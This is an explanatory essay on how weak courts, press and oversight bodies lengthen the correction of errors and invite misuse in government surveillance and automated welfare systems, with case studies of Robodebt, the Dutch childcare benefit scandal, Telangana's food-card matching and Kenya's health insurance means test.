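# How Weak Accountability Institutions Change the Risks of Government AI

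## Accountability institutions and how they limit harm from government AI

Surveillance and administration are two government uses of artificial intelligence that directly affect individuals. Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or profiles people from images, communications or records. Its main form is facial recognition. For example, a camera at a metro station entrance photographs each passenger, software converts each face into a string of numbers, and the police get an alert when those numbers closely match those for someone on a watchlist.

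Automated administration is the use of software to make or strongly influence official decisions about individuals, such as who qualifies for a benefit, who owes a debt and whose claim looks fraudulent. In a common example, a family applies for a food subsidy, and a clerk enters the roofing material of their house, the number of animals and the number of people living there. A formula, which economists call a proxy means test, predicts the household's income from these traits, and the office grants or refuses the subsidy based on that prediction.

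Both kinds of system can do harm that nobody intends. The passenger may merely look like a wanted person. The family may have a good roof because a relative abroad paid for it, but no income. Denying that family a benefit it is entitled to is a wrongful exclusion. Harm that the government did not intend is error, while misuse is the deliberate use of a system against critics, rivals or disfavoured groups, for example when police load a watchlist with the faces of people who attended an opposition rally. Error can move towards misuse over time, as when an agency learns that its formula is cutting off eligible families but keeps using it because it welcomes the savings.

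An accountability institution is a body that can make the executive explain its conduct and face consequences. Courts, parliaments, auditors and regulators are the usual examples. A free press also counts because, although it cannot give orders, it can publicize the executive's conduct, which has political consequences. AI makes it especially hard for the executive to explain its decisions, because the official who signs a refusal may not know how the software reached it, and the company that wrote the software may treat its method as a trade secret.

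### Independence in law and in practice

An accountability institution is of little use if the executive controls it, so political scientists study how independent these institutions are. They distinguish de jure independence, which is written in law, from de facto independence, which an institution shows in its behaviour. For judges, de jure independence consists of rules such as fixed tenure, a protected budget and an appointment procedure that involves more than one branch of government.

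Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, further divide de facto independence into autonomy and influence. A judge has autonomy if the ruling reflects what the judge sincerely thinks about the case. A judge has influence if, in addition, the government carries out the ruling even when it would rather not. If a family is wrongly cut off from a subsidy, a court with autonomy but no influence may rule that the formula is unlawful while the ministry goes on using it.

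The same two senses apply to other institutions. A statute may forbid ministers to instruct a data protection authority, while the same ministers can cut its budget every year. Written rules are a poor guide to practice, at least for courts, where Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found the two at best weakly correlated across countries.

### How researchers measure institutional strength

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, asks scholars and other country experts to rate matters such as how far the legislature constrains the executive. Over 4,200 experts cover more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Several experts usually rate the same country, and a statistical model weighs their answers and gives the result a margin of uncertainty.

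The World Justice Project (WJP), a non-profit, scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1 on eight factors, including constraints on government powers, open government and regulatory enforcement. The 2025 edition of its index drew on more than 215,000 household surveys and 4,100 surveys of legal practitioners and experts. Reporters Without Borders publishes the best-known press freedom ranking, which combines a questionnaire for specialists with a count of abuses against journalists.

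All these measures have declined recently. The World Justice Project's *Global Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* (2025) reported that independent auditing and oversight of government had weakened in 63% of countries over the previous year. Legislative checks on the executive and judicial limits on government power each declined in 61%. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026) reported that judicial limits fell again in the project's 2026 index, this time in 63% of countries. Overall scores fell in 62% of countries, compared with 68% the year before. V-Dem's data for 2025 show freedom of expression declining in 44 countries, according to WEXFO (2026), a Norwegian forum on free expression.

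Percentages of this kind count countries without measuring how much each one changed, and the change in any one year is usually small. In the 2025 WJP index, the average score fell by 1.07% among countries that deteriorated and rose by 0.52% among those that improved. A 1% drop in a survey-based score is a poor guide to what will happen to someone who appeals against a benefits decision next month, but such drops matter when they accumulate. Rzeczpospolita reports that more than 86% of countries have had at least one lasting decline over five years in the index's safeguards against authoritarian rule.

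Two reputable measures diverge widely on the United States. The V-Dem Institute's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026) reports that the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% within one year and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 nations. Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026) reports that the United States ranks 30th in the 2026 WJP index after a fall of 1.8%. The two projects cover slightly different months, but most of the gap probably comes from what they measure. V-Dem's index concentrates on elections, liberties and checks on the executive, while the WJP's overall score also includes order and security, corruption and the working of the civil courts, which change slowly. The component scores for courts, legislatures or auditors are therefore a better guide to whether the checks on a government's AI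 are weakening than the headline score, which can hide such a change.

Even the components omit a lot, such as whether a judge can demand the source code of a fraud-detection system, or whether the national auditor employs anyone who could read it. A national score also averages over people with very unequal access to the institutions it describes. For example, a seasonal worker disputing a welfare debt usually has no lawyer, whereas a company disputing a tax assessment does.

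Counting a court's judgments and how often the government complies with them can also make a weak court look strong. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that a court may avoid cases that would bring it into conflict with the government. Its remaining judgments then look impartial, and the government obeys nearly all of them because they require nothing it would refuse to do. Potential litigants who expect to lose also stay away, so the cases that would have revealed the court's weakness never arise.

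As Democracy Without Borders notes, V-Dem cautions that its classification is less certain for countries near the threshold between two regime types. The results of a study comparing AI use in democracies and autocracies can therefore change if a few borderline countries are classified differently.

### Correction as a chain

Stopping a harmful system takes several institutions, but a score for courts or the press measures only one. The process has five linked steps.

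1. Someone detects the harm. A family that loses its subsidy knows that the money has stopped. It may not know that software made the decision, or that thousands of other families had the same letter.
2. The harm becomes public, through a newspaper, an audit report, a parliamentary question or a court filing.
3. A body with authority orders a change. This may be a court, a regulator, or a parliament that amends the law.
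4. The government complies and stops the practice.
5. The government repairs the damage by restoring benefits, refunding money, deleting data or paying compensation.

The first four links determine the correction time, which runs from a system's first harmful decision until the practice stops. Repair comes afterwards and has its own delay.

If any link fails, at least some victims are left without a remedy. The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities that each link holds given that the earlier ones did. The following numbers are hypothetical. If each of the five links holds with probability 0.9, the chain holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so even a country with good institutions throughout would leave about four in ten harms without a full remedy. If each link holds with probability 0.5, the chain holds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If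 four links hold with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, the chain holds with probability of about 0.07, which is not much better than when every link is mediocre.

The value of a reform therefore depends on the state of the other links. In the country with one broken link, raising that link from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the chance of full correction from 0.07 to 0.59. In the country where every link is at 0.5, raising one link to 0.9 increases the chance only from 0.03 to 0.06. A donor who pays for an excellent data protection authority in a country without a free press or obedient ministries may get very little for the money. The same arithmetic applies to compensating safeguards, which are measures intended to limit harm where an ordinary accountability institution is missing or weak. For instance, a rule that the agency must tell every applicant when software has scored the application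 can do some of the work of journalists at the first link, but it does nothing about a government that ignores court orders.

Multiplying a country's separate scores for its press, courts and parliament would be correct only if these institutions failed independently of one another. Often they do not, because one executive can weaken several at once. Political scientists call the gradual weakening of checks on an elected government backsliding. Staffan Lindberg, who leads the V-Dem team, describes the US administration as undercutting checks and balances, politicising oversight bodies and intimidating the judiciary while also attacking the press. An ordinary election result can also weaken a legislature's check on the executive, without any intimidation. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, summarises V-Dem's finding that legislative constraints on the US president dropped steeply because the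 president's own party controlled Congress.

When the links tend to be strong or weak together, the average chance of correcting a failure rises, but countries with weak links fall far below that average. Suppose that each of the five links has a 0.9 chance of working in half of all countries and a 0.1 chance in the other half. The average link then has a 0.5 chance of working, which would suggest a 3% chance of correction. The true average is about 30%, because the stronger half corrects 59% of its failures. In the weaker half, the chance is one in 100,000.

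When one party controls several institutions, they also stop serving as back-ups for one another. Suppose that a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each have a 50% chance of bringing about the change. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. If one party controls all three, so that they act together or not at all, the chance is only 0.5. A constitution with many oversight bodies therefore offers much less protection once a single leader chooses who runs them.

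A weak institution also weakens the others in the chain. Lindberg and colleagues find that freedom of expression has been the most common target of autocratising leaders over the past 25 years, followed by the rule of law and checks on power. An attack on the press first reduces detection and publicity, which then limits the courts, because they cannot rule on an abuse that nobody has brought to them. Weak enforcement affects the earlier stages too. If ministries ignore judgments, victims see no point in suing, and reporters have fewer court files to work from. Decline can be reversed. Poland's WJP score has risen by 4.22% since 2023, the largest three-year improvement of any country, and the WJP attributes this to the recovery of democratic controls and institutional safeguards.

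### The cost of delay

The chain gives the odds that a government corrects a harmful system. The harm that builds up in the meantime grows more steeply with time than one might expect.

Suppose that a system makes n decisions a month, each about a different person, and that a share e of them is wrongful. It then wrongs ne people a month. If the practice stops after a correction time of T months, the number of people wronged is

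people wronged = neT.

The total burden also depends on how long each person waits. Someone wronged in month t suffers for the remaining T − t months until the practice stops, and then for a further R months until repair arrives. Summing T − t + R over everyone wronged between month 0 and month T gives

person-months of harm = ne(T²/2 + TR).

The squared term arises because a longer correction time both adds new victims and prolongs the wait of everyone already in the queue.

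For example, if a welfare agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and 5% are wrongful, it wrongs 500 people a month.

| | Faster correction | Slower correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correction time T | 24 months | 72 months |
| Repair delay R | 12 months | 36 months |
| People wronged | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Average wait per person | 24 months | 72 months |
| Person-months of harm | 288,000 | 2,592,000 |

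Tripling both delays triples the number of victims and multiplies the harm by nine, even though the software and its error rate are the same in both columns. If the agency with slow correction halved its error rate to 2.5%, it would still cause 1,296,000 person-months of harm, four and a half times as much as the agency with faster correction causes at 5%. This is the main reason to study institutions alongside accuracy.

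The formula also helps set priorities. In the faster case, stopping the practice one month earlier saves nearly 18,000 person-months, while speeding up repair by one month saves 12,000. Stopping earlier saves more because it spares 500 people altogether. An interim order that suspends a doubtful system while the court considers the case can therefore do more to limit harm than generous compensation at the end.

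Weak links in the chain lengthen T. Suppose that victims and their supporters get one serious attempt a year to stop the practice, and that it succeeds only if the first four links all hold. If each link holds with probability 0.9, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.66, and the first success takes about a year and a half on average. If each link's probability falls to 0.5, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.06, and the average wait is 16 years. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how institutions that look only moderately worse on paper can make the delay many times as long.

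The model treats every month of hardship as equally bad, but a family that lost its food subsidy may have sold its animals by the third month, and a later refund will not bring them back. It also assumes that nobody gets an individual correction before the general one. Where appeals are quick and inexpensive, many people will get one, so the true burden is lower than the model estimates. Finally, the model assumes that repair does arrive, which understates the burden when a government stops a practice but compensates nobody, because R then has no end.

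Measuring harm in months works less well for surveillance. A false match at a metro gate may keep a passenger at a police station for only an afternoon. But a watchlist entry that stays in the system is much more like a wrongful debt, because the same person can be stopped at every gate until someone deletes the entry.

### How expected punishment deters misuse

So far the purpose of the system has stayed fixed, and institutions have affected only how long its errors last. They also affect what officials use the system for. An official who considers turning a facial recognition network against the opposition has something to gain, such as a promotion or an election victory for the party. The official also has something to lose if the matter comes to light and a court or parliament imposes a penalty. In the simplest model of deterrence, which economists use for crime in general, the official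 refrains when

probability of punishment × penalty > gain.

The probability of punishment is also the product of a chain, but the last link is a sanction instead of repair. A penalty ten times as large as the gain deters an official whenever the chance of punishment exceeds 0.1. With the earlier illustrative values, this penalty deters in a country with every link at 0.9, where the chance of punishment is 0.59. It does not deter in a country with every link at 0.5, where the chance is 0.03, or in the one with a single broken link, where it is 0.07. In the country with every link at 0.5, the penalty would have to be more than 32 times the gain to deter. Harsh sanctions in a surveillance statute are therefore a weak substitute for a realistic chance that someone will apply them.

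As accountability institutions weaken, error grows gradually because correction slows down, but misuse can appear suddenly. A small decline in institutions may leave the use of a camera network unchanged for years. After a further small decline, officials may start using it for a different purpose because the expected penalty has dropped below the gain. The cameras, the software and the vendor contract can all remain the same.

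Officials in the model are more calculating than many real officials. Some would refuse an order to track protesters out of professional habit or conviction, even if they were sure they would go unpunished. Others face no personal risk because the law fines the agency instead, and taxpayers pay the fine. A government with a secure majority can also legalize the misuse, so that no one can be punished for it. Deterrence works best against officials who are personally liable under a law that the executive cannot easily rewrite.

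Misuse of government AI can also weaken the institutions that should deter it. If reporters believe that the police can trace their sources through phone records or cameras, some will drop a story before anyone threatens them. KEYT reports that V-Dem's researchers consider media self-censorship a growing problem in nearly 40 countries and describe it as a pre-emptive step to avoid censorship or persecution. The researchers do not attribute it to AI, but surveillance AI can make such fears more reasonable, and when reporters drop stories, later abuses are less likely to be detected.

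### Why comparisons between countries mislead

If weak institutions prolong errors and invite misuse, one might expect the record of known scandals to be worst where institutions are weakest. The record does not show this, and part of the reason is detection bias: the distortion that arises because harms are best documented where the press and courts are strongest. Suppose that a country with strong institutions wrongly cuts off 1,000 families and that journalists and courts document 60% of the cases. Another country cuts off 5,000 and documents 5%. The public record then shows 600 cases in the first and 250 in the second, although the second did five times the harm. (These numbers are again illustrations.)

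Australia ranked 11th of 143 countries in the WJP's 2025 index, as Giannini (2025) reported for the news agency AAP. It also ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients and is now one of the most thoroughly documented failures of automated administration. The case shows that a highly ranked democracy can do this kind of harm on a large scale, but not that such harm is more common in Australia than in countries where no inquiry has investigated it. For the same reason, an absence of scandals in a country with a censored press is little evidence that its government's software works well.

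A related problem is that researchers can measure correction times only for systems that someone eventually corrected. Where institutions are weak, the worst systems are still running, perhaps unnoticed, so they are missing from the average. Comparisons of known cases therefore tend to understate how slow correction is in these places.

Institutional scores are least reliable in the countries where the question matters most. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found that measures of judicial independence have larger errors and more gaps in underdeveloped states. Researchers often test a result by repeating the analysis with a second measure, but this excludes countries for which the second measure has no data. The measures already agree on the remaining countries, so the result looks more reliable than it is.

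A further complication is that rich countries tend to have strong institutions. According to Libertad Digital, countries with a gross domestic product per head above the world average of $14,406 score 0.68 or more in the 2026 WJP index. This is only a tendency, since Hungary's income is well above that average and it ranks 78th. The Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2026), which cover 171 countries over thirty years, also show a strong association between freedom and prosperity.

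A rich government can also afford other ways to reduce error, such as keeping its population register up to date, training caseworkers and staffing an appeals office. This ability to carry out policy is called administrative capacity, and it is distinct from accountability. If a poor country's subsidy formula excludes more eligible families than a rich country's, the cause may be weak courts or a ten-year-old household survey. Researchers cannot determine which from a simple comparison of the two countries.

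With surveillance, the bias can run the other way, making the effect of weak courts look smaller than it is. A government needs cameras, engineers and clean databases to track its critics by machine, and many governments with weak courts cannot afford them. Low capacity, rather than accountability, then keeps misuse down. The danger becomes visible when such a government acquires the means.

Without statistical adjustment for income, a study overstates the effect of institutions, but full adjustment may understate it. The Atlantic Council's researchers regard a strong rule of law as a prerequisite for broad prosperity. If they are right, income is partly a result of good institutions, so holding it constant removes some of the effect being measured.

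Comparing one country with itself over time avoids part of this problem, because a government can weaken its courts and oversight bodies much faster than national income or administrative skill usually changes. The US score on V-Dem's index, for example, fell 24% in a single year. If the use of a surveillance system changes after such a fall while the budget and technology stay about the same, the institutions are a more plausible explanation than they would be in a comparison of rich and poor countries. Detection bias remains, because an attack on the press that permits new abuses also reduces the number reported. Documented cases may therefore level off or decline while real ones increase.

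## Automated welfare decisions in Australia, the Netherlands, India and Kenya

Four systems have left enough evidence to trace a failure from the first wrong decision to the repair: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority's risk scoring of childcare benefit, the record matching that the Indian state of Telangana used to remove families from its food subsidy, and the formula that sets health insurance premiums in Kenya. Australia and the Netherlands score near the top of the usual rule-of-law indexes, and India and Kenya score well below them. But India and Kenya have judges who sometimes rule against the government and reporters who can publish what they find, so the comparison is between strong institutions and middling ones.

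### Australia: debts from averaged income

Australian social security payments depend on recipients' earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report themselves. The tax office holds the total that an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Robodebt divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the software flagged a possible overpayment.

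Take someone who is out of work for the first half of a year, receives 13 fortnightly payments of A$500 and correctly reports earning nothing. In the second half this person has a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the person should apparently have received

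500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

in each of the first 13 fortnights. The apparent overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, and the true debt is zero. (The payment rules here are simplified.) For someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, the average equals the truth and the method does no harm. It fails for people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are common among benefit recipients. Justice Murphy, who wrote the 2021 judgment, thought this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

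The recipient then had to show that the flag was wrong. As Justice Beach explained in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), anyone who did not provide enough information to explain the gap owed the debt by default. The government collected by reducing later benefits, taking tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but their average income could not prove it.

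Several institutions saw the problem early. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, and the government also had legal advice that the method was unlawful. But each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep sending the same letter to other people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, but it ran for about two more years. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

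Court cases ended the scheme. In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged averaged debts in the Federal Court on behalf of two women. The government wiped the first woman's debt, so the court no longer needed to rule on the method. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded that the debt of the second woman, Deanna Amato, had no valid basis. The correction time was about 52 months.

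Repaying and compensating the victims took much longer, and the amount grew as more evidence emerged. The government promised in 2020 to refund what it had recovered, and had paid back A$707.9 million by June 2021, when Justice Murphy approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. He considered that sum very favourable to the victims because the debts had been or would be refunded, and the remaining claims were mostly for interest and uncertain to succeed. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, then found such evidence and reported in July 2023. The class action's lawyers went back to court with a claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million.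 The new settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness after the death of a relative whom the scheme had pursued.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. After the litigation funder's A$35 million commission, they will receive roughly A$3,500 each on average. The article also puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it unlawfully claimed. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

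Punishment has been light. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission that led to the scheme. The anti-corruption commission sent neither case to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. An official considering a similar deception today would risk exposure about a decade later but might not be convicted.

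### The Netherlands: risk scores and all-or-nothing repayment

Dutch childcare benefit covers much of what working parents pay a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on estimated income and hours, and settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 the authority scored applications with a risk classification model, a program that learned from past cases which applications were likely to contain errors. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but could not see the reasons for a score. The model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

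The score affected only who was investigated. The size of the debt depended on how the authority interpreted the childcare law. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and a parent who could not prove the full contribution lost the entire benefit for the year. For example, suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, with the state paying €10,000 and the parent €2,000, but the parent had receipts for only €1,800. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the documented cost, it would fall to about €9,833, and the parent would owe about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent owed €10,000, about 60 times as much. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, so they had to repay debts of this size at once.

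Even an accurate risk model would have led to ruinous debts under this rule, because it would have found real but trivial gaps in the paperwork. If officials had selected cases at random, the rule would have harmed fewer people and would not have disproportionately harmed foreign citizens. An audit of only the software's accuracy would therefore have missed the rule, which was the more damaging part of the system.

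The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in 2017. From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed the wider pattern, working with victims' lawyers and two members of parliament. The administrative courts had mostly made matters worse, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019. The risk model remained in use until about 2020.

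In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, the legislature and the administrative courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month. A full parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed. Parliament had itself demanded tougher enforcement after a 2013 scandal about organised benefit fraud, and had passed the laws that left officials little room for leniency. Strong accountability institutions can therefore push the executive towards a harmful policy when the harm falls on people whom few politicians want to defend.

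The state then offered generous compensation but was slow to organise it. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000 and has many public debts cancelled, and those who lost more can claim further damages. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims by 2025. The flat sum let the government pay quickly without calculating each loss, but it overpays some families by design, since a parent who lost €2,000 receives the same minimum as one who lost €30,000. Parents with the heaviest losses benefited less from this approach because their claims for further damages still needed individual assessment, and many were still waiting in 2025.

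### Telangana: a rickshaw puller with another man's car

India sells subsidised grain to about two-thirds of its population. To qualify in Telangana, a family must have a low income, own no car or business, and have no member in regular employment. Officials used to check this through visits and documents. From 2016 the state gave them Samagra Vedika, software from Posidex Technologies that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Officials could overrule the software but had to give reasons and evidence.

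The databases have no common identification number, and the same name may be recorded with initials, alternative spellings or missing parts, so exact matching would miss many true links. The software therefore uses entity resolution, which estimates whether two records refer to the same person. According to Amnesty International, such a program generally begins by cleaning the records and grouping those that look roughly alike, to avoid comparing every record with every other. It then scores each pair within a group on the similarity of names, addresses and dates of birth, and clusters the records it has matched to one person.

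Lowering the score that counts as a match finds more undeclared cars but also links more cars to the wrong people. Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad, and the software linked him to a car that belonged to a man called Syed Hyder Ali. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the family's food card was cancelled in 2016, and that officials rejected an application to renew it in 2021 because of the car, when Ali was dying of cancer. His wife, Bismillah Bee, traced the car's real owner with the help of a local charity. The officials accepted that the software was wrong but still refused her, saying that the family earned too much, which according to the report was untrue.

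Adding databases increases the risk of such errors. In an illustrative case, if ten databases hold facts that can disqualify a family, and each wrongly attaches a record to 0.5% of eligible families, then 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of eligible families have at least one false record. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice they probably concentrate on people with common names, so fewer families are affected, but those families are more likely to have several false records.

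Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, without notice. Not all of these decisions came from Samagra Vedika, which was introduced only in 2016. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, but the state's High Court dismissed the case in March 2021. In April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India called the High Court's order "cryptic" and directed the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field.

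By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed. The Pulitzer Center's reporters took this to show that at least 7.5% of the cards were wrongly rejected, but that does not follow, because only about a quarter of the cancelled cards led to an application. Families who knew they had been rightly removed had less reason to apply, so applicants were more likely than average to have been wrongly removed. But some wronged families had moved away, had not heard of the review or had given up. The error rate for all cancellations would be only 0.8% if every wronged family was among the 15,471, but it could be far higher than 7.5% if many wronged families did not apply.

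Timing is a further problem, because officials checked whether families qualified in 2022, not when they lost their cards. A family that owned a car in 2016 and sold it in 2020 could be approved even though the original cancellation was correct. Another could have lost its card because of a false match, then been rejected in 2022 because a daughter had since found a regular job. Rejections are also weak evidence that the software was right, because the officials doing the checks worked for an administration that could look for a new reason when the old one failed, as Bee's experience shows. Still, more than 15,000 families qualified for food when officials finally checked. The state had previously said that it linked vehicles or houses to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and had corrected most of these errors. The 7.5% figure does not directly refute this, because it measures something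 else.

Outsiders could not settle the question by examining the software. The state refused to release the source code under India's freedom of information law because it said the company had rights over it, and Amnesty International abandoned an audit because it could not get access. In November 2023 the High Court declared another woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a card whenever the state next issued new ones. Records had also wrongly listed her husband, who has a leg paralysed by polio, as a car owner. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after her family lost its card. In 2025 a new state government began a large distribution of cards, which entitle families to food from then on but do not compensate them for the years they went without a card.

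### Kenya: predicting what people can pay

Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the national health insurer in October 2024. Salaried workers pay 2.75% of their wages, which their employers deduct. Most Kenyans work informally and have no payslip, so the authority predicts their household's income from 43 variables, such as the material of the roof, the type of toilet and whether the household owns a radio. It then charges the household 2.75% of the predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month. Governments normally use this method, called a proxy means test, to choose who receives help, but Kenya also uses it to set how much households pay.

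#### Why the formula overcharges the poor

The model is a linear regression. It gives each trait a weight and adds up the weights, which a computer chooses to make the predictions as close as possible to what households in a survey consumed. The best prediction for a set of traits is the average consumption of all households that share them. A family that has an iron roof, a radio and a secondary school certificate but has lost its harvest consumes less than most families with the same traits. The formula assigns it their average, which is too high. It underestimates the consumption of a rich family with a modest house.

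Statisticians measure how well a regression fits with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the formula accounts for. If y is a household's true consumption (on the logarithmic scale that Kenya's model uses), m is the average for all households and ŷ is the prediction, the straight line that best describes how predictions vary with the truth is

ŷ = m + R²(y − m).

With an R² of 1, the model would predict every household's consumption exactly. With a lower R², its predictions are closer to the average than households' actual consumption is. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, rebuilt the Kenyan model and obtained an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. If a typical rural household consumes 8,000 shillings a month, the model would predict about 5,800 for one that consumes 4,000, which would then pay 45% too much. It would predict about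 11,000 for one that consumes 16,000, which would pay 31% too little. Better variables would reduce the distortion, but no set of weights chosen in this way can remove it while R² is below 1.

The designers could still decide who would bear the errors, for example by lowering every prediction so that fewer poor households paid too much. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told reporters for Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) that the government preferred to assess the rich correctly, even if that meant overcharging more of the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never complain, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. The design's fairness therefore depended on an appeals process that poor people could use.

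The minimum payment of 300 shillings a month also overcharges some households. It is 2.75% of a monthly income of about 10,900 shillings, so any household with less pays a higher share even if the prediction is perfect. A household with 6,000 shillings a month pays 5%, the same share that the authority has criticised the old insurer for charging some informal workers.

#### Warnings, disclosure and the audit

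A few days before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight told the authority that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind it included too many middle-income households and too few from the poorest areas, and prices and incomes had changed since officials collected the data. IDinsight proposed adjustments that by its own estimate improved predictions for low-income households by 7%, but it did not guarantee that the model as a whole would improve. It also proposed a way for people to contest their assessment. The launch went ahead on schedule. An engineer who had worked on the model told Africa Uncensored that the government asked whether the model could be made to bring in more money.

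The official gazette had published the formula in March 2024 but left out the household traits that went into it, so nobody outside could test it. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan investigative outlet, requested the details under the Access to Information Act. When the authority did not respond, the reporters complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. In November 2025 the authority disclosed the variables, the type of regression and the survey it had used to train the model, but withheld the weights.

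Lighthouse Reports was able to recover the weights. It obtained the same 2021 survey of about 17,000 households from the national statistics bureau, split it into urban and rural households, fitted a regression to 80% of each group and tested the result on the remaining 20%. Academics at three universities reviewed the replication. Lighthouse and its partners, Africa Uncensored and *The Guardian*, published the results in May 2026.

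The rebuilt model's predictions were correct for 16% of the poorest households and too high for 80%. They were too low for more than 60% of the richest. The model placed 39% of the households in the bottom 40% by consumption above that group, and more than half of those in the bottom quarter above that quarter. An elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County told the surveyors that they sometimes skipped meals. They had a radio, a covered toilet and one year of vocational school between them, and under the model they would pay more than two and a half times the correct premium.

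When Lighthouse applied IDinsight's adjustments, the share of low-income households placed in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%. IDinsight had estimated an improvement using its own, newer survey, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But Lighthouse's test shows that hand-written corrections can make a formula less accurate for the people they are supposed to help.

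The replication may differ from the real system, because the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions without disclosing it, and real applicants may answer a form on their phone differently from how they would answer a trained surveyor. The errors are also not especially large for a proxy means test. Lighthouse cites an assessment for the Australian aid agency in which such tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries. But Kenya's errors do more damage, because a family with an inflated premium must find the money or risk being refused treatment, whereas a family that misses out on a cash transfer is no poorer than before.

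#### The authority's reply and what has changed

The authority answered within days. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that it called proxy means testing a recognised international practice. It said that 92% of informal households pay 850 shillings a month or less, with 45% paying between 300 and 500 shillings and 47% between 501 and 850. It also said that the state pays the whole premium for households it identifies as destitute.

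These figures show the size of the premiums but not whether they are correct. A premium of 501 to 850 shillings implies a monthly income of roughly 18,200 to 30,900 shillings. The authority could check how many households in that band earn that much by comparing a sample of assessments with a careful survey of the same households. It offered anyone with a wrong assessment a review and a prompt response, and said it was simplifying appeals. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how Florence Atieno, a resident of a poor district of Nairobi, used the automated appeal line while pregnant and received a refusal without a reason.

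By then, the High Court had already declared the launch unconstitutional, ruling in March 2026 that the government had started the scheme before the system was ready (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). The petitioners had sued in September 2024, before anyone outside could show that the formula was biased. With more than 18.7 million people enrolled, the judge left the scheme in operation. He ordered the government to file a plan within 90 days that included fair means testing for informal workers, and to report progress quarterly for a year.

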